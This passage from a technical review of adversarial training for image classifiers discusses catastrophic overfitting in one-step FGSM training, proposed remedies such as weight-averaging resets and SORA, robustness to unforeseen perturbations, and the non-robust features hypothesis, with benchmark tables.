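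Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This is clearly true of PGD training without weight averaging, which reached only 44.33%. No one-step method in the benchmark beat PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. LIET beat it by 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet (64 × 64 pixel images in 200 classes), but this is less than the variation between runs. Pan is one of LIET's developers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

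The spread of 5.33 points for FGSM with a random start is a warning that something went wrong in at least one run.

### What collapses in catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within one epoch, but still resists the one-step attack used in training. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is gradual.

Teymourian and colleagues recorded an extreme case when they trained a small network on Tiny-ImageNet with plain FGSM. It correctly labelled 36.6% of unaltered test images, 88.2% of FGSM examples and 0.01% of ten-step PGD examples. The FGSM changes were helping the network identify the label, much as the stored changes helped the classifier in the earlier linear example.

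A simple loss function shows how this can happen without raising the training loss. Suppose the loss on an image depends only on how far an attacker moves it in the FGSM direction, and for a move of s steps out of 255 it is

0.5 + s × (8 − s) / 8

The loss is 0.5 on the original image, so the correct label has a probability of 61%. Halfway to the edge of the budget, at a distance of 4, the loss rises to 2.5 and the probability falls to 8%. At a distance of 8, the loss is back at 0.5. FGSM measures a rising slope at the original image, moves the full distance of 8 at once and lands on the far side of the peak, where the training loss is as low as if there had been no attack. Further training with FGSM doesn't lower the peak, because no training image lands on it. PGD, moving 2 at a time, stops at the peak and fools the network.

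Teymourian and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network trained at 8/255. Its accuracy on FGSM examples dropped sharply when they reduced the step to 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting" because the network has learned to resist changes of particular sizes.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved both the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. All three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The average cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD attack directions fell from 0.82 to zero, so FGSM no longer pointed towards harmful changes. The averaged weights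 kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

Pan blended the averaged weights with the current, collapsed ones in different proportions and generated new attacks against each blend. From the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robustness to PGD fell by 69% to 77%. The slope of the loss therefore gives a training algorithm almost no guidance back to the averaged weights.

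Weak tests can make the collapse look like an improvement. After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, but a ten-step attack still fooled the network on most images. A developer who tested with only three steps to save time would have chosen the worst version of the network.

The images became vulnerable at different times. About 16% of the previously robust images failed at least 100 batches before the typical one, mostly ones where the correct label had only a small lead over the others. In a second, separately trained network, images became vulnerable in a partly similar order.

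Weight averaging also explains why plain FGSM reached 37.28% in the FastAT Benchmark. The averaged weights change slowly when a run collapses, and the benchmark kept the epoch from each run that did best against PGD on held-out images. Teymourian and colleagues instead followed the training setup of Wong, Rice and Kolter, and their FGSM networks had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with all four architectures. The benchmark's figures are a fair guide to what a careful developer can obtain, but they don't show many of the collapses.

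### Why does it happen?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion blamed misaligned gradients in 2020. If the gradient points in the same direction everywhere within the budget, one FGSM step finds the worst change. If it turns, the step can miss. In the example above, the slope is +1 at the original image and −1 at the end of the step. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(gradient at the image, gradient at a random point nearby)

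The penalty is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Misalignment between them accurately describes how the attack fails, but it doesn't explain why training gives the loss this shape.

Lin and colleagues drew attention to abnormal adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the original images even though the attack was meant to raise it. They become common in a collapse, and training on them may distort the loss further. However, they are unlikely to be the first cause, because other signs of collapse appeared earlier in one of Teymourian and colleagues' runs. The gradients began to lose their alignment around batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged around batch 3,825. The share of abnormal examples started to rise only after that.

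A third explanation is that the collapse resembles a backdoor, a hidden pattern that an attacker plants in training images so that the network learns to react to it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM changes contain a faint pattern for each class, and the network learns to read the label from it. They tested this by penalizing changes that resemble the average for their class. At a budget of 16/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed to 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty and finished at 14.76% with it. The penalty also lowered clean accuracy from 80.80% to 73.34%.

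A weight penalty based on the same idea provides further support. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks have a few unusually large weights, and they penalised weights many times the average size in their layer. The penalty is negligible for a weight three times the average, but it grows exponentially and becomes strong beyond about eleven times. It prevented the collapse in all three runs. They also used it in standard training on CIFAR-10 images with a faint pattern deliberately added for each class. It raised accuracy on clean images from 17.5% to 86.7% with patterns of up to 4/255, but from 9.9% to only 46.6% with patterns of up to 8/255.

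Other parts of their evidence fit less well. The attack patterns for different classes were distinct in a stable network but overlapped completely after a collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the network using them to identify the class. Zhao and colleagues accept that the class patterns make up only a small part of the changes in one of the two methods they studied. The published formula for their first penalty depends on the weights only through a sign function, whose slope is zero. Taken literally, the penalty could not affect training, so the formula must leave out some detail of the program.

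Pan's explanation is weight drift. The training loss is almost flat between the robust and the collapsed weights, so random variation between batches can move the network from one to the other, and nothing moves it back. This explains well why a collapsed network rarely recovers. It explains less convincingly how plain FGSM training collapses, because Pan also reports that the weights there drift persistently in one direction and that the average eventually follows, which random variation alone would not cause.

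More than one of these explanations could be true. A network that learned to read labels from FGSM changes would have a low loss at the end of the FGSM step and misaligned gradients, and its training loss would hardly change. A remedy's success does not show which explanation is right, because methods based on each of the four have prevented collapses in some settings.

### Resetting the weights to their average

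Since the averaged weights stayed robust, Pan proposed switching to them when the current weights fail. After every epoch, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below the best result so far, the program resets the weights to their running average. It does this at most five times, at least three epochs apart.

Running the check on 1,000 images, at 21 units each, adds less than 9% to the computation for an epoch of FGSM training. The FastAT Benchmark already makes this kind of check to choose the best epoch.

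The reset threshold must be chosen carefully. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never dipped more than 6.5 points below its best, and the smallest dip at the start of a collapse was 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of 8 triggered a reset in time, and the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, after the collapse had begun to affect the average too, and the network finished at 7.94%.

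Pan combined the resets with a new one-step method that penalises differences between predictions in two ways, one taken from NuAT. On CIFAR-10, this method collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy in two of four runs without resets. With resets, all four runs finished between 50.19% and 50.61%, averaging 50.45%. PGD training with weight averaging had reached 50.49%. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD.

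However, the resets can explain only one of the two rescues. They occurred in a single run, three or four times (the text and a table differ). The other run that had collapsed before was repeated with the same random seed and finished normally without a reset. Its earlier collapse had not shown on the held-out images, so the reset rule could not have caught it. Pan mentions that added measurements change the sequence of random numbers and therefore which runs collapse, which may explain why this run finished normally. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

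The method also reached 27.15% on CIFAR-100, against 26.90% for PGD with averaging, and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, against 19.77%. No reset occurred in these runs, so the gains came from the one-step method. Its penalties needed different weights on each dataset. Pan chose these weights by comparing AutoAttack results, apparently on the test images, and choosing them this way could easily produce the quarter-point advantage on CIFAR-100.

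Resets did not help plain FGSM training, which finished at 38.34%, about the same as in the benchmark. The only support for the proposal is a recent preprint by a single author, which used networks from one small family and images no larger than 64 × 64 pixels. The figures for other methods come from the benchmark that the same author led. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments independently yet.

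### How reliable are the remedies?

The main remedies differ more in reliability than in average accuracy. N-FGSM starts from random noise larger than the budget and does not bring the result back within it. ELLE, like GradAlign, penalises a curved loss, but it measures the loss itself instead of its gradients. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time on CIFAR-10 |
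|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 5,612 s |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 2,943 s |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 2,605 s |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 27.15 ± 0.04% | about 3,800 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 7,027 s |

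Averages can be misleading here. ELLE's result on CIFAR-10 is what one would expect if two runs had finished near 47% and the third near 3%. NuAT, one of the best methods on CIFAR-10, did worse than plain FGSM on CIFAR-100.

GradAlign is reliable in this table but saves little time. Its penalty depends on gradients, so each update has to calculate how those gradients change with the weights, which takes much more computation than an ordinary backward pass. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, longer than PGD training. It also fails under larger attacks, and at 16/255 it collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs. Their own penalty on large weights prevented a collapse, but under AutoAttack it did no better than an earlier method that keeps predictions for original and altered images close (15.70% against 15.82%).

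The choice of network matters as well. Teymourian and colleagues trained four architectures on CIFAR-10, with these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28 | SENet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 42.48 ± 0.23% | 14.15 ± 20.01% | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 27.49 ± 19.44% |
| GradAlign | 42.49 ± 0.39% | 42.49 ± 0.05% | 43.63 ± 0.34% | 42.41 ± 0.21% |
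| NuAT | 45.90 ± 0.09% | 18.60 ± 19.21% | 7.13 ± 3.58% | 10.53 ± 7.74% |
| N-FGSM | 43.95 ± 0.23% | 43.96 ± 0.31% | 45.26 ± 0.19% | 43.93 ± 0.23% |
| SORA | 43.83 ± 0.31% | 43.97 ± 0.29% | 44.96 ± 0.33% | 43.82 ± 0.27% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 42.30 ± 0.32% | 42.24 ± 0.40% | 42.69 ± 0.41% | 42.72 ± 0.16% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.15 ± 0.19% | 46.46 ± 0.17% | 47.17 ± 0.61% | 46.42 ± 0.47% |

Judging from the averages and spreads, about a third of the runs using FGSM with a random start avoided collapse on ResNet-18, and about two thirds did on SENet-18. None did on WideResNet-28. N-FGSM takes no longer than ordinary FGSM and never collapsed in these tests. It was about two or three points less accurate than ten-step PGD, but more accurate than two-step PGD, which takes 7 units per image compared with 5 for N-FGSM.

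### Choosing the step size from the curvature

SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' own method, tries to avoid stepping over the peak of the loss. It compares the slope in the attack direction at the start of a step with the slope at the end. If r is the second slope divided by the first, and the slope changes at a constant rate, the peak is at

step size / (1 − r)

In the earlier example, the step is 8, the slope goes from +1 to −1, and r is −1. The formula gives 8 / 2 = 4, which is where the loss is highest.

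The slope at the end of the step comes from the backward pass of the weight update, so SORA needs no extra pass. But this slope is available only after the attack, so the program sets the step for the next batch using a running average of r from earlier batches. It replaces the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and limits the resulting step size to twice the budget. It then draws each colour value's step at random between zero and this size, so the attacks vary.

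The cosine between the same two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, gives early warning of a collapse. It began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies separated. They suggest that a program could train with FGSM and switch to PGD whenever the cosine drops. Earlier work decided when to switch by monitoring accuracy under PGD, which takes much more computation.

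On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step almost throughout. Its adjustment therefore did practically nothing, and its accuracy was about the same as N-FGSM's. The differences were larger on ImageNet-100, a set of full-sized photographs in 100 classes, and on PathMNIST, which contains small microscope images of colorectal tissue:

| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
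|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

AAER, Lin and colleagues' method, penalises abnormal adversarial examples. Both AAER and N-FGSM failed almost completely on PathMNIST, which shows that a remedy that works well on CIFAR-10 may fail on other datasets. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the step-size adjustment from SORA, its accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%.

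The comparison on PathMNIST favours SORA somewhat, because the researchers used that dataset to choose two of its three settings, while the other methods kept settings from earlier work. The researchers searched for better settings for several competitors, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere. SORA is also sensitive to its settings, since raising its constant from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered its accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 19.90%. The ImageNet-100 result is better evidence that SORA works on other datasets, because the researchers did not adjust any settings there.

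Searching for settings can cancel the computation saved by one-step training. One-step training takes about 5 units of computation per image and ten-step PGD training takes 23, so five trial runs of a one-step method take more computation than a single PGD run.

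## Does it protect against kinds of attack absent from training?

Adversarial training protects a classifier best against the kind of change it trained on. Some protection extends to larger changes of the same kind and to changes measured in another norm, but very little extends to rotated or warped images. Training on several kinds of attack, or on changes that keep an image visually similar, gives broader protection, but usually protects less against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks than specialised training does.

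### Larger changes of the same kind

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) calls an adversary "unforeseen" if he can make every change allowed in training and some others. The simplest case is an adversary with a larger budget, ε. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because the attacker keeps all his earlier options, but it need not collapse. For example, a linear classifier's margin shrinks at a constant rate as ε increases, even beyond the training budget.

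Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested this on deep networks. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, each with a different ℓ∞ budget, and attacked them all with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps out of 255. For each attack, they calculated a score:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack)

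The last column gives the mean score for six other attacks, which include fog and snow:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score, ℓ∞ attack | Mean score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The network with a training budget of 1/255 scored 46.4 against ℓ∞ attacks, although five of the six attack sizes exceeded that budget. Larger training budgets gave better protection but lowered clean accuracy. The test was fairly lenient, because each attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing an error of any kind.

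### Why protection in one norm need not carry over

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows many small changes to an image but no large change to any single value. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full amount gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Changing one value by the same amount gives a distance of 0.031, and changing all three colours of one pixel gives 0.054. The permitted changes form a cube in 3,072 dimensions, and its corners are 55 times as far from the centre as the middle of each face.

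An ℓ2 budget of 1 allows changes within a ball instead of the ℓ∞ cube. The attacker can change every value by up to 4.6/255, or change four values by 0.5 each, which is about 16 times what the cube allows per value. Training inside the cube never includes such large changes. The cube would need an ℓ∞ budget of 1 to contain the whole ball, and that budget would let the attacker replace the entire image.

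Protection in one norm can even reduce protection in another. In the earlier linear example, ten pixels had a strong signal of 0.11 and ninety had a weak signal of 0.01, and adversarial training shrank the weights of the weak pixels towards zero. Suppose all the remaining weights are 0.1 in size. The table gives the smallest change that brings the margin to zero before and after the weak pixels drop out. It includes the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes:

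| Norm | All 100 pixels | Ten strong pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| ℓ2 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| ℓ1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The classifier becomes much more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and somewhat more robust to ℓ2 attacks, but less robust to ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ1 attacker can concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels, which leaves less evidence for a classifier that relies on only ten pixels than for one that relies on many.

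Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this conflict can be unavoidable. They used an artificial problem from Tsipras and colleagues that has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, and 10,000 weak ones. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but reversing all the weak ones would take a total change of 600.

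Reversing the strong feature of inputs from class +1 produces exactly the same distribution as reversing the weak features of inputs from class −1. A classifier that labels one kind of altered input correctly must therefore mislabel the other. Its average error over the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than giving every input the same label.

### How classifiers fare under other attacks

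Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 against one attack each and tested them against four. The warping attack shifts parts of the image slightly, and the recolouring attack changes its colours. They used AutoAttack for the two norms. The last column counts an image only if the network resisted all four attacks:

| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
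|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |

Training against ℓ2 attacks protected against ℓ∞ attacks better than the reverse. The geometry suggests this, since the ball of changes allowed in ℓ2 training contains a cube more than half as wide as the cube allowed in the ℓ∞ test. On ImageNet-100, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy was 55.7% under ℓ∞ attacks but only 3.7% under ℓ2 attacks, while the ℓ2-trained network's was 46.1% under ℓ∞ attacks and 41.0% under ℓ2 attacks. Training in either norm protected well against recolouring, probably because recolouring makes limited changes across the whole image, but didn't help much against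 warping.

Rotating and shifting images gives a similar result. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 4/255. When the attacker could instead rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, its accuracy was about 9%, compared with 5.9% for a standard network. A network trained on rotated and shifted images resisted those changes well but had 0.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

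In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench against attacks in several norms. Accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average across the norms than under ℓ∞ attacks, and 23.5 points lower in the worst norm. It was consistently lowest under ℓ1 attacks. These figures need caution because the abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but that gap was 11.2 points in the experiment. The drops also depend on the budget chosen for each norm, and a larger ℓ1 budget would have made them bigger.

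Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, accuracy was below that of random guessing. This is less surprising given that an attacker who can choose from 180 settings needs only one that works, while no attack can lower the accuracy of random guesses.

### Fog, snow and other unforeseen attacks

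Kang and colleagues designed the ImageNet-UA benchmark to test classifiers against attacks that developers had not used in training. Its six attacks are ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG data, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The weather attacks use gradients to find the fog pattern or snowflakes that most harm the classifier's performance. Random fog and snow had little effect on classifiers, but the optimised versions caused confident errors, even though the snowflakes became fainter during the search.

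ℓ∞ training improved the mean score on these attacks up to a budget of about 4/255. Beyond 8/255, the score fell while the ℓ∞ score continued to rise, so a developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have missed the decline. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had begun to fit ℓ∞ changes too closely. ℓ2 training did better, with a mean score of 50.7, and helped considerably against every attack except fog. Networks trained directly against one of the attacks scored over 80 on it, so there was still much room for improvement.

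Testing at a single attack size can hide a lack of protection. One ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist elastic warping at small distortions, but its accuracy fell sharply at larger ones. The score therefore covers six sizes.

Some training methods that don't use adversarial examples also helped. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a standard ResNet-50's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2, less than half the score from ℓ2 training. The model's accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 94.2% to 95.1%.

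### Training against several attacks

The obvious remedy is to include more attacks in training. Tramèr and Boneh compared two objectives for n kinds of attack, where Sᵢ is the set of changes that attack i can make:

average: min over θ of E[ (1/n) × Σᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

worst case: min over θ of E[ max over i of max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The first objective trains on one adversarial example from every attack. The second also runs every attack but trains only on the example with the highest loss, which matches an attacker who picks the most effective attack for each image. Under both objectives, the search time grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

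The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy when the attacker can choose between two attacks for each image. The last row is the best result possible if a single network matched the specialised networks on both attacks and all its errors fell on the same images:

| Training | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, average objective | 59.4% | 65.2% |
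| Both, worst-case objective | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| No conflict between attacks | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Joint training recovered most of the missing protection, leaving a loss of about five points. Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the loss appeared only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they could not find features that resisted both attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* suggested that random restarts might lower these accuracies, but Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10.

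Joint training did much worse on MNIST, where a network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks kept only about half its accuracy. The cause was partly gradient masking, which PGD training can evidently produce too. Like Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the network learned thresholds that ignored dark pixels. An ℓ2 attacker can push a few dark pixels past the threshold, but the slope below it is zero, so PGD doesn't find this change. The training attacks therefore failed, and the network appeared robust until Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that don't need gradients.

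An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for example by using half the budget of each. For a linear classifier, mixing norms gives no advantage. If one attack lowers the margin by a and another by b, using a share β of the first budget and 1 − β of the second lowers it by βa + (1 − β)b, which is never more than the larger of a and b. The effect of rotation on the margin is not additive like this. Mixing rotation with ℓ∞ changes lowered the jointly trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, while mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

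Adding attacks to training did not help in every experiment. Kang and colleagues trained networks against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together. This took twice as much computation as ℓ2 training but raised the best mean score on the six unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

### Limiting visual similarity instead of a norm

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the norm with an estimate of how different two images look. Their measure, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), runs both images through an image-recognition network and compares the internal signals:

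d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of signals from all the network's layers, rescaled so that large layers or strong signals don't dominate. Shifting an image slightly can produce a large distance in the usual norms but barely changes these signals.

To check the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of original and attacked images, each for one second, and asked whether the two images were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers for seven kinds of attack. With AlexNet as the recognition network, the average distance for each attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

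Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses the usual min-max objective but allows any change with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Projecting an image back into this set is difficult, so the training attack instead maximises

loss − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The second term is zero within the budget and penalises any excess. The recognition network can be a fixed AlexNet or the classifier itself. The following CIFAR-10 results compare PAT with worst-case training on all four attacks from the earlier test:

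| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, classifier's own signals | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet signals | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

PAT resisted the four attacks together slightly better than training on them directly, and it took a quarter of the time. The version that used AlexNet even resisted warping better than training specifically against warping. However, PAT was much less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks than ℓ∞ training, and the AlexNet version lost over 20 points of clean accuracy compared with standard training.

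On ImageNet-100, with JPEG changes as a fifth attack, PAT kept 32.5% accuracy when the attacker could choose any of the five, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. But a stronger perceptual attack lowered PAT's accuracy to 2.4%, so the method gives hardly any robustness to the full set of changes it is meant to cover, which doesn't include visible patches.

### Natural changes in the data

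Laidlaw and colleagues also tested PAT on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which contain images with random corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects. These corruptions differ from attacks because nobody has searched for the most harmful pattern. Classifiers trained with PAT were more robust to them than classifiers trained on norm-bounded attacks.

More varied training data may also help. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers on six kinds of altered image. These included ImageNet-C, artistic versions of objects from ImageNet-R, and photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The share of correctly classified images that became errors followed the formula

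error rate after the change = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

The formula gives 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion, a small improvement for over 18,000 times as much data. Larger datasets also tended to be used with larger models, so part of this improvement may be due to model size. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a reduction of 13.4 points. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection and had an average error rate of 10.3%. Two SigLIP models came close, but were trained on about 155 times as much data.

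These classifiers had not been trained against norm-bounded attacks, so the results show what else improves robustness to natural changes, but not how far the protection from adversarial training extends to them. In a smaller experiment, Zimmerli and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with geometric patterns laid over half of the images. This protected the networks against patterns with a different structure, but not against new colours. Six people who classified images with these overlays were right more than 93% of the time, even when the patterns were strong.

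### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that attackers rarely have a reason to keep their changes within a small norm. They looked for a real system where the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

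They illustrated the point with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the most robust known at the time against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Their attack changed only background pixels at least three steps away from any bright part of the digit, but it could change them by any amount. People could still read the digits, yet the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, required no knowledge of the network and typically found an error within six attempts.

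An attacker who can choose the image may not have to alter it, because he can submit ordinary photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. With Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, this would take about 21 photographs on average after standard training but about eight after PGD training, because PGD training lowers clean accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues therefore argue that a defence that increases ordinary errors should count as less secure unless its developers can justify the trade-off.

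Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed in part. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. FGSM examples are a tiny fraction of all possible images, but an attacker can produce them reliably. He also defended small-norm attacks as basic research that may later help with security. According to the paper, he and his colleagues had meant these attacks as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 the best solutions had not.

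The usual reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that small-norm robustness is a minimal test, or, as Croce and colleagues call it, necessary but not sufficient. An attacker who can make any change that preserves an image's content can also make small ℓ∞ changes, so a classifier that fails against the small changes also fails against the larger set. This reasoning is sound when the attacker controls the exact colour values, as with an uploaded file, but it is weaker for a street sign that a camera captures from different angles. The test is also better for rejecting classifiers than for ranking those that do well, since Kang and colleagues' networks with the highest ℓ∞ scores were not the most resistant to other attacks.

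## Do adversarially trained classifiers judge images more as people do?

Adversarially trained classifiers rely less than standard ones on patterns that people cannot see, and the changes that fool them are more likely to fool people too. Their judgements still differ greatly from human ones. Four leading ImageNet models predicted people's answers no better than chance on images designed to make two robust classifiers disagree.

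### Patterns that people do not use

Standard training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people notice it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many attacks work by changing such patterns. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. If there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the feature has an average of zero, then

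usefulness = E[ y × f(x) ]

usefulness under attack = E[ min over δ in S of y × f(x + δ) ]

A robust feature still predicts the label under attack. A useful non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. Adversarial training discourages a classifier from relying on non-robust features, like the weak pixels in the earlier linear example. The hypothesis also explains why attacks transfer, since networks trained separately on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features.

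To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. For each training image, they took another image at random and altered it until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the training image. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. Because the starting image was chosen at random, any features left over from it were unrelated to the label and could not help a classifier.

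A new network trained on these images with standard training reached good accuracy on the ordinary test set and resisted attacks fairly well, even though its training included no adversarial examples. When the researchers built the images with a standard network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held for new networks with other architectures. The training data can therefore affect a network's robustness even when the training method stays the same.

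### Learning from wrong labels

The other main experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the image with that label. To a person, the result looks like a collection of ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained new networks on it and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels:

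| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the stricter test. If every cat in the training set has the label "dog", a network that learns what cats look like will mislabel the cats in the test set as dogs. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the slight alterations, which contain information about real dogs that the network can use.

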